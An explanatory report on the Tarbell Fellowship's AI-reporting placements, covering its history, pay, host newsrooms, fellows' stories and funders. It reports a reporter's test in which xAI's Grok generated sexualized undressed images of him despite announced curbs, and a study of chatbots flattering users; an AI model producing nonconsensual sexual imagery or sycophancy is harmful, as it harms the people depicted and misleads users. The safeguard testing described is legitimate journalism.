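# The Tarbell Fellowship's newsroom placements for reporters covering AI

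## What is the Tarbell Fellowship, and how are fellows matched with newsrooms?

The Tarbell Fellowship is a one-year program that trains people to report on artificial intelligence and then pays for them to work as reporters for nine months in an established newsroom, such as TIME or The Guardian. The nonprofit Tarbell Center for AI Journalism runs it. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, described the Center as "close to the AI safety movement", the loose network of researchers, advocates and donors trying to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Cillian Crosson is the executive director and Sawyer Bernath the operations director. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists a team of twelve as of October 2026. The Center also makes grants for AI reporting and funds residencies for senior writers.

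### Origins

The fellowship began in 2022, before the Center took its present name, as a project of Training for Good, an organization that ran fellowships to move professionals into careers in policy and journalism. Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new nonprofits, had incubated Training for Good in 2021. In a request for funding, Tarbell credited Crosson with founding Training for Good and launching the fellowship. Media Rights Agenda's *Tarbell Fellowship Opens for Early-Career Journalists* names Jan-Willem van Putten as co-founder and director.

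Tarbell still used its older name on a donation page from around 2024, where it told donors that it operated as "Players Philanthropy Fund DBA Training for Good". This was a fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity (here a Maryland trust) lends a project its tax-exempt status and accepts donations on its behalf.

The fellowship did not focus on AI at first. Training for Good's original call for applicants, which closed in October 2022, was for journalists with up to five years' experience who wanted to cover matters "such as global poverty and existential risks" (dangers that threaten humanity's survival or long-term future). Fellows would spend two weeks in Oxford and then work mostly remotely. They would receive up to $50,000, which could support freelance reporting as well as a placement.

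More than 950 people applied for the 2023 cohort. Tarbell reported five full-time fellows in its funding request and seven fellows in its call for 2024. Part-time fellows would explain the difference, but neither document mentions any. One of the five expected to make a career covering global development, another expected to cover nuclear policy, and a third was writing about intimate partner violence. For 2024, Tarbell narrowed its support to reporters covering AI.

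In its 2024 call, Tarbell argued that people who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI neglect journalism as a career, and that the possible catastrophes (researchers losing control of AI systems, malicious actors turning them into weapons) got much less attention than they deserved. On its donation page, Tarbell focused more on the shortage of reporters, estimating that there were "just a few dozen full-time AI reporters". It blamed the economics of journalism for how little was spent on investigating AI companies, and added that reporters often complained of having too little time to cover what they wanted to.

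Tarbell gave no count to support the estimate, and the field has grown since. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator whose review Manifund reprints, wrote in November 2025 that there was "a lot more tech reporting and more every day." He doubted whether people trying to enter the field needed fellowships, but still thought the program was a reasonable use of a small amount of money per person. The Center now puts more emphasis on the newsrooms. Its latest call for applications, *Tarbell Center fellowship applications are now open* (Roush, 2026), appeared on a news site for business journalists and described the goal as giving newsrooms "the capacity they need" to cover the technology.

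### From application to placement

The application form for the 2027 cohort opened on September 28, 2026 and closed on November 22, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page. For the previous cohort, this first step took about an hour and required a CV, some short answers and one to three writing samples, according to Mediabistro's *Tarbell AI Journalism Fellowship*.

The work test follows in December or January. In the 2026 round, it was a timed writing task of two to four hours on AI journalism. Tarbell has graded at least some writing without the grader knowing who wrote it. Its July 2024 advertisement for a fellowship manager listed duties that included blind-grading samples and interviewing candidates from an initial pool of more than 1,000.

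If the London reporter does well, the Center will interview them in January or February 2027, and newsrooms will interview them in February or March. The Center names its fellows in late March.

For 2024, Tarbell planned to choose the cohort in early January and finalize placements by March, so successful applicants would become fellows before finding a newsroom. Under the 2027 timetable, newsrooms meet candidates before the Center selects anyone, so editors can now influence who becomes a fellow as well as where each fellow goes.

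The Center sets the test and decides which candidates reach the newsrooms. In the 2024 funding request, Tarbell said it would connect fellows with suitable outlets and arrange the interviews. It called the matching "relatively bespoke", based on each fellow's skills and each outlet's needs. The outlets conduct their own interviews, so editors can presumably turn down a fellow they don't want.

The Center did not specify in its 2026 call who has the final say over a placement, either in the version that Mediabistro carried or in the longer one in Journo Resources' *Tarbell AI Journalism Fellowship, Tarbell Center*. It also did not explain how many newsrooms each applicant would meet, whether candidates and editors rank one another, or what happens to a strong candidate whom no newsroom picks. Fellows "secure" a placement, which suggests winning a job, but in the 2024 call Tarbell also promised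 to "match fellows with outlets". An arrangement in which the fellow and the newsroom must both agree, with the Center as intermediary and paymaster, best fits both phrases.

Fellows' work rights limit which newsrooms they can join. As of September 2026, the partner newsrooms were in Hong Kong, London, Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco, Seattle and Washington. The Center aims the program mainly at people who already have the right to work where those newsrooms are, and warns that visa sponsorship is uncommon and needs the outlet's approval. In practice, a reporter who can work only in Britain is competing for places in London, while an American can consider five cities. The Center sounded more open a year earlier, when its 2026 call invited applicants "from around the globe" and offered help with visas in some cases.

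Training runs from June 7 to August 6, 2027. The course is remote and full-time, with graded assignments and guest lectures. Past speakers include Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times. The Center tells fellows not to combine the fellowship year with a graduate degree. In 2024, the course took about ten hours a week for eight weeks and covered the technical basics of AI and its governance. It now takes nine full-time weeks and also teaches journalism.

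After the course, fellows attend the summit, a week of speakers, workshops and networking provisionally set for August 16 to 20. The Center pays for travel and accommodation. The 2026 cohort's summit was in the San Francisco Bay Area, while the first fellows went to Oxford for two weeks. The newsroom placement runs from September 2027 to May 2028.

### Position, pay and terms

Fellows work as reporters in their host newsrooms. The Tarbell Center describes them as "fully embedded", which would ordinarily mean that the host's editors assign and edit their work. Tarbell expected its 2024 fellows to write mainly about AI, probably on a technology or politics desk. In its mission statement on the job site Idealist, the Center promises that the journalists it supports follow "their own investigations, not our preferences".

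The Center provides the money, but it is less clear who legally employs the fellows, and the employer may well differ between placements. In the 2026 call, the Center named no employer and told applicants that "placement details vary by outlet". The Center's own page now refers to "salaries", which may point to formal employment, although the notice Roush posted for the same cohort still says "stipend". The outlet's veto over visas suggests that the newsroom is the employer in at least some cases. In July 2024, Tarbell was seeking an operations manager to coordinate with placement organizations on outgoing grants, so some of the money may reach fellows through the newsroom's payroll.

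Pay has risen quickly. The figures below come from each year's call, and each cohort is named after the summer it starts.

| Cohort | Fellows | Senior fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | up to $50,000 | no separate band |
| 2026 | $60,000 to $80,000 | $90,000 to $110,000 |
| 2027 | $75,000 to $120,000 | $115,000 to $135,000 |

The 2025 figure comes from Tarbell's call for applications. In a fundraiser that year, the Tarbell Center told donors the maximum was $70,000, so some of that cohort may have earned more than the table suggests. In 2026, pay depended on location, and the higher band was for senior fellows. For 2027, an ordinary fellow's pay depends on experience as well as location, and the best-paid ordinary fellows will earn more than a senior fellow in a cheaper city.

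Senior status has become harder to get. For 2026, senior fellows needed five years of full-time work in journalism or AI, and they had to spend about five hours a week helping with mentorship and workshops during the summer course. For 2027, the Center asks for at least seven years of professional experience and reserves the title for fellows with the strongest records.

The period these sums cover is unclear. In the 2026 call, the Center offered the stipend "for the duration of their placement", which is nine months, while Journo Resources listed the same figures as annual pay. At the bottom of the scale, the stipend would be roughly $6,700 a month on the first reading and $5,000 on the second. The first reading would also mean that the stipend does not cover the ten weeks of full-time training that the 2026 cohort did before their placements. In 2024, Tarbell offered up to $50,000 "pro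 rata", which comes to $37,500 for nine months.

A placement can also last longer than nine months. For the 2025 cohort, Tarbell was open to funding extensions of up to 24 months if there was "mutual interest"; the Center now mentions one possible additional year. In at least one early case, Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropy now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant to Training for Good partly so that a current fellow could stay on.

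### The changing description of the ideal applicant

In its 2025 call for applicants, Tarbell sought people who hoped to build a career in journalism and were "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". Applicants did not need to have worked in journalism, AI governance or technical research, though it helped. Tarbell posted the call on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Many of the movement's members prioritize the risks of advanced AI.

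The Tarbell Center's *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* (2025), posted on the same forum that November, changed the wording. It kept the references to experience and to hoping for a career in journalism, but Tarbell now sought applicants who were "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence", which could describe someone optimistic about AI as easily as someone afraid of it.

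The 2026 call had two smaller edits in the same direction. The 2025 call had opened its case for journalism with the claim that people interested in reducing AI risk neglect the profession, and the 2026 call left this out. One reason given in 2025 was that journalists could "drive engagement with specific policy proposals & safety standards"; the 2026 version kept the policy proposals but dropped the safety standards. Both calls included the other two reasons, leading the public debate and holding the major AI labs accountable.

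For 2027, the Center describes the program as one for "journalists and subject-matter experts interested in covering artificial intelligence". The notice that Roush posted refers to training the next generation of AI reporters and doesn't mention applicants' attitude to risk. This omission may not reflect a change in the program, because the 2025 and 2026 posts were written for the same forum, while Roush's readers are business journalists, and the Center might have written differently for them in any year.

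The Center still cited AI's risks when explaining the program's purpose in its 2026 call, as carried by Journo Resources. It told applicants that many experts fear AI could help terrorists cause pandemics, enable devastating cyberattacks or strengthen authoritarian governments' hold on power. The 2024 and 2026 calls both require, in nearly the same wording, that fellows want to understand the truth of a story "even when it conflicts with prior beliefs".

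## Which newsrooms have hosted fellows?

At least 16 newsrooms have hosted a Tarbell fellow. Seven of them first appear as hosts for the 2025 cohort, which was about twice the size of the previous one. The Center names outlets in its calls for applicants, but not the fellows who worked there. Most known pairings of fellows and newsrooms come from reporters' own biographies or notices about their new jobs.

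### The first two cohorts

TIME probably hosted a fellow from the first cohort, in 2023, though not every fellow in that cohort needed a newsroom. According to his TIME author page, Will Henshall was an "editorial fellow" covering technology and was writing about AI regulation by September 2023.

Henshall's connection to Tarbell is an inference. TIME published his article "Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI" in March 2024, and the Tarbell Center later included it in a list for donors of stories it was proud to have supported. As of July 2024, Tarbell had not begun giving reporting grants and had funded only two writers in residence, Shakeel Hashim and Nathaniel Popper, so the fellowship is the most likely source of Henshall's support. Tarbell also told job applicants that month that it had supported someone to write for the New Yorker, but it didn't call this a placement.

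The 2024 cohort started in winter, unlike later ones. Its fellowship was due to run from January to December, according to fundsforNGOs' *Applications open for Tarbell Fellowship Programme 2023* (2023). In one part of its July 2024 job advertisement, Tarbell named five hosts: MIT Technology Review, TIME, The Information (a subscription site covering the technology business), Euractiv (which covers European Union policy) and Lawfare (which covers national security law). In another part, it named the same five and Ars Technica, a technology site.

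Sources differ slightly on the size of this cohort. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, a critical article from late 2025, puts it at seven fellows. Lynette Bye writes in *AI Journalist*, a page on her website, that she was one of eight chosen from more than 500 candidates. Someone may have dropped out, which would explain the difference. Bye names no host newsroom. There were six hosts for seven or eight fellows, so either an outlet took more than one fellow or somebody worked independently.

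Her figure also implies a smaller field than in 2023, perhaps because Tarbell had by then restricted the program to AI.

### The 2025 cohort

The Washington Examiner counted 16 fellows in the 2025 cohort. Tarbell had listed twelve host organizations when it invited applications. Seven of the twelve also appear in later accounts of the program's hosts: MIT Technology Review, the Los Angeles Times, TIME, The Verge, the South China Morning Post, The Information and ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology.

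The other five were Euractiv, Lawfare, The Dispatch, Understanding AI and Platformer. An advance list is weak evidence that a placement happened, since a newsroom could still have turned down every candidate it met. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) cites Kevin Roose's statement that Casey Newton had worked with the Center through his technology newsletter, Platformer, but that work may not have involved a fellow.

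In its next call for applicants, which Journo Resources published, the Center named Bloomberg, The Guardian and NBC News as 2025 placements, though none of them had been on the advance list. A shorter version on a job board for Hispanic journalists, NAHJ Careers' *Tarbell AI Journalism Fellowship* (2025), adds the South China Morning Post and ChinaTalk. *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* (Roush, 2026) adds MIT Technology Review. The evidence for The Information is weaker. The Washington Examiner listed it among outlets where the program "places reporters", alongside six that certainly had 2025 fellows, but gave no year for any of them.

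Four reporters from this cohort have a documented host:

- **Robert Hart** joined The Verge in London, as Roush (2025), in *Hart now covering AI for The Verge*, reported that September. He had been a senior reporter at Forbes, where he led breaking news coverage of science, technology and health from the London desk.
- **Elissa Welle** covered AI for the same site from New York. She joined in 2025, according to The Verge's *Elissa Welle*, a copy of her author page. She had written about science and health for Reuters and Stat News, and before that had researched brain-computer interfaces for a PhD.
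- **Nilesh Christopher** went to the Los Angeles Times, according to Roush (2025), in *Christopher to cover AI for LA Times*. He had just spent a year as a Nieman Fellow, on a Harvard program for working journalists, and had earlier been South Asia correspondent for Rest of World, a site about technology outside the West.
- **Jared Perlo** worked at NBC News. The evidence is NBC News Clone's *Jared Perlo*, an unofficial copy of the network's author page. NBC took on its fellow about a month before announcing major layoffs in October 2025, according to the Washington Examiner.

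Hart and Christopher both held senior fellowships. Tarbell had not advertised this tier for their cohort and must have added it by September 2025. The new tier might explain why the Center quoted donors a higher maximum stipend that year.

Their careers show that the program was also paying for experienced reporters to change beats, not just for new reporters to enter journalism. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, described fellows as generally "reporters at the beginning of their careers", which may be true of most of the 16.

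Two more reporters worked at TIME, but their placements are harder to date. TIME's author page *Tharin Pillay* describes Pillay as an editorial fellow supported by Tarbell. TIME's *Nikita Ostrovsky* describes Ostrovsky as an AI reporter supported by the "Tarbell Center". The organization was not yet using that name in its July 2024 advertisement, so he probably belongs to the 2025 cohort or a later one.

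### Hosts and fellows by cohort

A blank in the fellow column means the source identifies the outlet but not the reporter. "Unclear" marks a placement whose cohort is uncertain.

| Cohort | Outlet | Fellow | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | TIME | Will Henshall (probable) | TIME; Tarbell Center |
| 2024 | Ars Technica | | Tarbell |
| 2024 | Euractiv | | Tarbell |
| 2024 | The Information | | Tarbell |
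| 2024 | Lawfare | | Tarbell |
| 2024 | MIT Technology Review | | Tarbell |
| 2024 | TIME | | Tarbell |
| 2024 | | Lynette Bye | Bye |
| 2025 | Bloomberg | | Journo Resources |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | | NAHJ Careers |
| 2025 | The Guardian | | Journo Resources |
| 2025 | The Information (probable) | | Washington Examiner |
| 2025 | Los Angeles Times | Nilesh Christopher | Roush |
| 2025 | MIT Technology Review | | Roush |
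| 2025 | NBC News | Jared Perlo | NBC News Clone |
| 2025 | South China Morning Post | | NAHJ Careers |
| 2025 | TIME | | Journo Resources |
| 2025 | The Verge | Robert Hart | Roush |
| 2025 | The Verge | Elissa Welle | The Verge |
| Unclear | TIME | Tharin Pillay | TIME |
| Unclear | TIME | Nikita Ostrovsky | TIME |
| Unclear | Semafor | | Tani |
| Unclear | CBS News | | Tarbell Center |
| Unclear | The Bureau of Investigative Journalism | | Tarbell Center |
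| 2026 | | | |

Pillay and Ostrovsky may be the unnamed TIME fellows of 2024 and 2025, so the rows can't be added up to count placements. For 2025, the table accounts for at least 11 of the 16 fellows. The other five could have gone to outlets that Tarbell named in advance or joined another fellow at one of the known hosts.

TIME has hosted most often. It appears in all three of the first cohorts, and Tani reported that it had hosted four fellows by December 2025. He also wrote that The Verge, the Los Angeles Times and The Information had each hosted "a series of fellows", and that The Verge largely treated its fellows like junior employees. However, both of The Verge's named fellows come from the same year. MIT Technology Review and The Information each appear in two cohorts. Editors who take a second fellow were presumably content with the first, although it is also easier to take on another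 reporter when someone else pays the salary.

The program placed fellows at more general-interest outlets as it grew. Of the six hosts in 2024, three specialized in technology, two wrote for policy specialists, and only TIME was a general-interest title. The 2025 hosts included a television network, a regional daily in Los Angeles, a national British newspaper and Hong Kong's main English-language paper. Fellows at these outlets could reach many people who don't read technology sites.

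### The 2026 cohort and the partner list

The 2026 cohort was due to enter newsrooms in September 2026, but the table lists no confirmed placements for it. The nearest evidence is the partner logos the Tarbell Center shows applicants, which include NPR, CNBC, Fortune, TechCrunch, USA Today, Scientific American, Science, The Seattle Times, The San Francisco Standard, Rest of World, The Wire China and the venture capital newsletter Newcomer.

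A logo means that the outlet has some agreement with the Center, but not necessarily that a fellow works there. NPR, for example, also receives grants from the Center. The logo files date from July 2026, when the 2026 cohort was in training and about to start work, so some of the outlets are probably that cohort's hosts. Others may have signed up for the 2027 cohort.

The evidence is stronger for CBS News, because the Tarbell Center names it as a past host as well as displaying its logo. The network is missing from the published lists of 2025 hosts, but those lists were partial, so its fellow could have come from either cohort. The Center also lists the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a nonprofit newsroom in London, as a past host, but gives no year for either newsroom.

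If most of the partners take fellows, the program will move further toward general audiences. NPR would bring it into public radio, and The Seattle Times would add another regional daily.

### The placement that Semafor ended

Semafor, a news site, had a Tarbell fellow on staff in 2025 but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work, according to Tani, Semafor's media editor. Tani did not name the fellow or say why Semafor ended the agreement.

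Going by the dates, the fellow could have come from the 2024 or 2025 cohort. Placements for the 2025 cohort began in September, and Tani was writing in early December, so a fellow from that cohort could have started and left by then. A fellow from the 2024 cohort could also have stayed on.

Semafor's decision shows that a host can end a placement early. The newsroom may have been unhappy with the work or had second thoughts about the funding. Tani argued in the same article that editors "may want to think twice" before accepting reporters paid by an outside group with a viewpoint, but he didn't connect this to his own newsroom's decision.

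### What fellows did afterwards

In a 2025 fundraiser, the Tarbell Center said that 42% of the fellowship's alumni had moved into journalism jobs at "leading outlets". The rest were freelancing, had left for "impactful roles outside of journalism", or had accepted 12-month extensions at their host newsrooms, with Tarbell still paying. The Center did not say how many alumni were in each of these three groups, or how many alumni were hired by their host newsrooms.

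It also gave no total, but five out of 12 fellows would fit, since that rounds to 42%. Tarbell reported five full-time fellows for 2023, and the Washington Examiner counted seven for 2024, which makes 12. The alternative counts for those years, seven and eight, don't produce 42% in any combination. The figure therefore probably represents about five people, and one more or one fewer would have changed it by eight percentage points.

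The 42% apparently excludes fellows on extensions, so it is a stricter measure than the share still working in a newsroom. But it doesn't measure how much the fellowship helped, because some of these reporters might have found jobs without it.

Bye seems to be among those who stayed independent. She publishes a newsletter that links to her work in other outlets, and she has a coaching practice.

The fundraiser came too early to cover the 16 fellows of 2025, whose placements were due to end in May 2026. Welle, at least, appears to have left The Verge. Her author page once listed her as "AI Reporter", but *Elissa Welle*, an unofficial copy of the page from 2026, lists her as "Former Tarbell AI Fellow". The Verge would probably have given her a staff title if it had hired her.

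## What have fellows reported during their placements?

Fellows have tested a chatbot's safeguards, explained how AI systems behave, covered a bill in Congress and reported on AI in China. Robert Hart's test of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is the best-documented example and drew attention from other outlets. It is hard to trace a change in any company's policy to a single fellow's story, including Hart's.

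### Robert Hart's test of Grok

At the start of 2026, people on the social network X began using Grok's new image editor to make sexualized pictures of real people without their consent. The Verge's *X grok ai deepfakes*, a digest of the site's coverage, cites a New York Times estimate that Grok shared 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. On January 8, X stopped non-paying users from making images by tagging Grok in a public reply, and it later announced that the Grok account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. Musk said Grok obeyed local laws and refused to produce anything illegal.

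Hart tested Grok by uploading several photographs of himself, fully clothed, and asking it to undress him. Grok did so for free in its app, in its chat window on X and on its website, where he didn't need an account. It also put him in various bikinis, but refused to do the same with photographs of women who had agreed to take part in the test.

Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) adds that Grok placed Hart in sexual poses, gave him a naked companion and drew genitals he had not asked for. Grok rarely refused a prompt, though it blurred some of the results.

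The method needed few resources and suited the question. Hart could consent to pictures of himself, so he could test the safeguard without wronging anyone, and Grok had no information showing that the user was the man in the photographs. Using photographs of both men and women also gave him his most useful finding, that X's new restrictions seemed to protect women better than men. His results from a single week can't show how often Grok complied with other users' requests.

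Journalists who asked for comment got an automatic reply reading "legacy media lies", according to Engadget. X later added a setting that was supposed to stop Grok from modifying a user's photos. The Verge tried it and found that it only stopped people from tagging Grok in a reply to the picture. Hart had uploaded his photographs directly to Grok, so the setting would not have closed the gap he found.

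Hart's story didn't prompt the official inquiries. Ofcom (the British communications regulator), the European Commission and California's attorney general had already opened investigations before it was published. Apple also threatened in January to remove Grok from its App Store, and told US senators it had contacted the developers after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage. Reporting on Grok evidently had some effect on Apple, but the articles that prompted the threat probably came before Hart's, which appeared weeks into the scandal.

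The problem also continued after the story was published. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images that were still on the platform. Hutchinson's *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (2026) reported that by November several plaintiffs were in court, alleging that the chatbot had created naked images from photographs of them as children.

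### Other work at The Verge

*Robert Hart*, a copy of his author page at The Verge, describes a wide beat that includes the ethics of AI, its uses in medicine, safety threats and the leading AI companies. *Meta is running get-rich-quick ads for its AI tools* (Hart, 2026), published on April 30, near the end of the usual nine-month placement, reported on how Meta was marketing its products. The story is about consumer protection rather than the catastrophes that many of the fellowship's donors worry about.

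Elissa Welle, The Verge's other known fellow, wrote about the copyright problems raised by a record deal for Xania Monet, an AI-generated artist whose lyrics appeared to be the only human-made part of the act. Her shorter items covered an estimate that Grok 4 had cost about $490 million to train and a new option to share customized versions of Google's Gemini chatbot. She isn't known to have worked at the site outside the fellowship, so these pieces probably date from her placement.

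### Explaining AI at TIME

Tharin Pillay's work at TIME is mostly explanatory. TIME credits him with 46 articles. The latest 15 appeared between October 23, 2025 and June 15, 2026, about two a month. He is unlikely to have written the other 31 in the few weeks between the start of the 2025 placements and October 23, so he was probably a 2024 fellow whose placement the Center extended. TIME still lists him as a fellow, so the recent articles most likely belong to his placement.

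The headlines and summaries of those 15 articles divide roughly as follows:

| Subject | Articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| How AI systems behave, and whether they have minds | 7 | the AI Village; Pokémon; chatbots' personalities |
| Effects on users | 3 | emotional support from chatbots; relying on AI to think |
| Business leaders and events | 3 | the head of YouTube; a dinner about AI and fashion |
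| Legislation | 1 | the GUARD Act |
| Year-end roundup | 1 | the strangest AI moments of 2025 |

In November 2025, Pillay wrote about the AI Village, an experiment in which the nonprofit Sage had models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others sometimes collaborate and sometimes compete. In January he explained why the most advanced models were so bad at Pokémon, a Game Boy game from the 1990s. Unlike a set of exam questions, the game takes many hours, so a player has to remember what has happened and keep to a plan. Another article described how the personalities of models such as Gemini and Claude can change in strange ways as companies update them.

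Sage had designed and run the AI Village, and Pillay described it to a general audience. This kind of reporting doesn't require leaked information. Its value depends on whether the reporter understands the experiment, and the fellowship's training ought to help most with that.

His articles about users were more skeptical of the companies. In "The Unregulated Rise of Emotionally Intelligent AI" (February 2026), he asked whether the millions of people who trust AI with their feelings could also trust the businesses that make it. An earlier article covered users' attachment to chatbots that companies later retire, and Anthropic's attempts to rethink the practice.

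In October 2025, Pillay wrote about the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already introduced. The bill would prohibit minors from using AI chatbots.

Pillay also covered stories that have little to do with AI risk. He interviewed Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, when TIME named him CEO of the Year, and reported on a TIME dinner at which panelists discussed a collaboration between Ralph Lauren and Microsoft. Nobody paying for coverage of AI's dangers would have commissioned the dinner story. Pillay's output looks like that of a junior magazine writer who takes the stories editors assign.

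### Favorable stories, and critical ones

In October 2025, the South China Morning Post's fellow published a favorable story about a Chinese technology firm that had reported more efficient research after adopting AI. A few days later, the fellow covered a study that found chatbots could be harming people's mental health by flattering them too much. The Washington Examiner described both stories while arguing that fellows who write positively about AI often write negative stories too.

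Neither piece was an investigation. The efficiency gain was the company's own figure, and a company that has spent money on AI has an obvious reason to say it worked. The flattery story relied on researchers with less of a stake in the answer, but it reported one study, and the question was far from settled.

According to Tani, fellows have produced "legitimately newsworthy scoops", some positive about AI and some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. NBC News's fellow, for example, broke the news of OpenAI's legal demands on nonprofits that had criticized it. Tani gave no example of a story critical of Anthropic. Such a story would be stronger evidence of a fellow's freedom than one critical of OpenAI, because he describes the Center's largest funder as having ties to Anthropic. Pillay has written about Anthropic's models several times, but his headlines and summaries don't suggest an exposé.

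### The stories the Center is proud of

In its 2025 fundraiser, the Tarbell Center listed twelve stories it was proud to have supported. The list covers the fellowship, reporting grants and residencies, and the Center did not say which program had paid for which story.

Five of the twelve stories appeared in Le Monde, Fast Company, FedScoop, WIRED and the Greek outlet Solomon. None of these is a known host, so the stories more likely came from grants than from placements. Two of them are among the most investigative on the list. FedScoop used material on the code-sharing site GitHub to show that a US government agency was interested in Grok, and Solomon reported on an American AI company that had avoided fines and defied regulators across Europe. Treating the whole list as the fellowship's record would credit the fellowship with both stories.

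The other seven stories appeared at outlets that have hosted fellows:

- The Information reported that state attorneys general had reprimanded OpenAI over child safety.
- MIT Technology Review published one story on AI's energy use and another on how to build better benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models.
- TIME published a warning from experts that AI could one day engineer a pandemic, as well as Will Henshall's "Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI".
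- The Guardian profiled a leading AI scientist who had left the United States for China.
- The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, with Politico, examined the British ambitions of Anduril, an American maker of AI weapons.

Fellows may have written most of these stories. But the Center also gives grants to freelancers and staff reporters, so someone who was never a fellow could have written a story in a host newsroom. Henshall's article is the most likely to be a fellow's work, though he is only probably a fellow.

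The seven stories at least suggest that the Center's interests extend beyond catastrophic risks. Only the pandemic and safety-testing stories deal directly with the severe risks that the Center describes to applicants. The other five are about children, electricity, measurement, migration and defense contracts.

### What people who deal with fellows say

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, gave the most detailed praise. Several journalists from the program had interviewed him for articles. In a review on Manifund's page about the Tarbell Center, he wrote that they were often less experienced than their senior colleagues but asked better questions and wrote better articles.

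By "better", Hobbhahn meant that they had read the paper they were asking about, often asked critical questions about the limitations of the research, and wrote articles with far fewer factual errors than he was used to. He also thought they cared more about accuracy than about attention-grabbing headlines. He said he didn't mean that they agreed with him.

These claims are specific, and a scientist is well placed to notice when a reporter has misunderstood his work. However, Hobbhahn was explaining why he was recommending a $10,000 donation to the Center, so he is both a source for fellows' stories and a donor to the organization that pays them. He named no articles, so nobody can check his count of errors. A researcher may also think well of any reporter who takes his field seriously. Still, Hobbhahn gained nothing obvious from the donation, and he may well have supported the Center because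 the reporters had impressed him.

He posted his review on September 21, 2025, when the 2025 placements had barely started, so he must have been judging mainly the earlier and much smaller cohorts. The review is therefore weak evidence about Hart or the fellow at NBC.

Other donors say less. Marcus Abramovitch, who gave $7,500, wrote that a couple of people had told him they were fans of the Center's reporters. He also called Hobbhahn's grant "a great sign", so his endorsement rests partly on Hobbhahn's. He worried that the Center was trying to grow extremely quickly and had not been very cost-effective in doing so, though he admitted he had not done many calculations. Zvi Mowshowitz said only that the Center had sponsored "at least one person" who went on to do good work.

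Tani's compliment about newsworthy scoops may be better evidence than any of these, because he made it in an article that warned editors about the arrangement. But his own newsroom, Semafor, never published anything by its fellow. Editors at other hosts have given no comparable public account of fellows' work. People familiar with the placements at Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge's parent company confirmed to Tani that editors there direct the fellows, but would not discuss the arrangements on the record.

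### What did the fellowship add?

A dozen hand-picked good stories are weak evidence of the usual standard of fellows' work. The Center says it has supported more than 50 journalists across its programs. They must have produced hundreds of articles, from which a critic could just as easily pick a dozen weak ones.

It is harder to work out what would have happened without the money. Grok is a useful case because so many reporters were covering the story, including Hart's colleagues Emma Roth and Hayden Field at The Verge. Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* describes a larger test, in which nine reporters gave Grok a series of prompts after X had announced its new curbs. Grok continued to produce sexualized images even when the reporters warned it that the subjects did not consent. If Hart had stayed at Forbes, readers would still have learned that the safeguards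 sometimes failed, but they might not have learned, or not as soon, that Grok treated men and women differently.

NBC's story about OpenAI is more likely than Hart's or Pillay's to be one that wouldn't have been published without the fellowship. It was a scoop, which is harder for another reporter to produce, while anyone with a phone could have run Hart's test and any political reporter could have read the bill Pillay covered. But if the people who knew about the OpenAI story were ready to talk to someone else, the fellowship may only have made it come out sooner.

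Without the fellowship, Hart would presumably have written about AI at Forbes. Moving to The Verge gave him more time for the subject, but Forbes lost whatever he would have written there. The fellowship probably makes a larger difference for a researcher with no journalism job to leave.

A placement's value also depends on what the newsroom would have done without it. If The Verge would have hired an AI reporter anyway, the Center's money mostly saved the company a salary rather than adding to its coverage. NBC News, which was about to announce layoffs, would probably not have paid for the post itself. Having a free reporter may also make it easier for a newsroom to lay off a paid one.

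The Tarbell Center reports to donors on the number of journalists it has supported, the outlets that have published them and the share of alumni who found jobs. It also counts citations of Transformer, a publication it founded that is separate from the fellowship. All of these figures measure activity, and none includes a comparison with people or newsrooms that did not receive its support.

Candidates who interview with newsrooms each year but don't get a place could serve as a comparison group. The Center could follow them for a few years to see how many became AI reporters anyway and what they published. It could also ask editors, before assigning anyone, whether they had the budget to hire for the beat. The results would be rough because there are so few fellows each year, and the rejected candidates would probably have been a little weaker to begin with. Even so, the results would be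 more informative than a count of alumni with jobs.

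## Does it matter who pays for the reporting?

There is no public evidence that a donor or the Tarbell Center has ever changed a fellow's story. The money could still matter, because the Center decides which candidates newsrooms meet and pays only for reporters who cover AI. The fellowship's defenders mostly talk about who controls the stories, while its critics are at least as worried about who gets the jobs and what those reporters cover.

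### Where the money comes from

Manifund's grants database lists about $26.0 million in grants to the Tarbell Center from 2022 to 2026, for all of its programs.

| Funder | Number of grants | Total given | Share of all funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | five | $23.1 million | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | three | $2.1 million | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | one | $593,000 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | one | $150,000 | under 1% |
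| Seven smaller donors | seven | $39,000 | under 1% |

Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, made his latest donation, of $807,000, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in September 2026. The EA Infrastructure Fund supports projects connected to effective altruism, and the Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI.

The total is slightly too high because it includes $28,650 that the Tarbell Center raised through Manifund and returned in September 2026. The Center returned the money because Manifund had decided to hire Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The returned donations included those from Marius Hobbhahn and Marcus Abramovitch.

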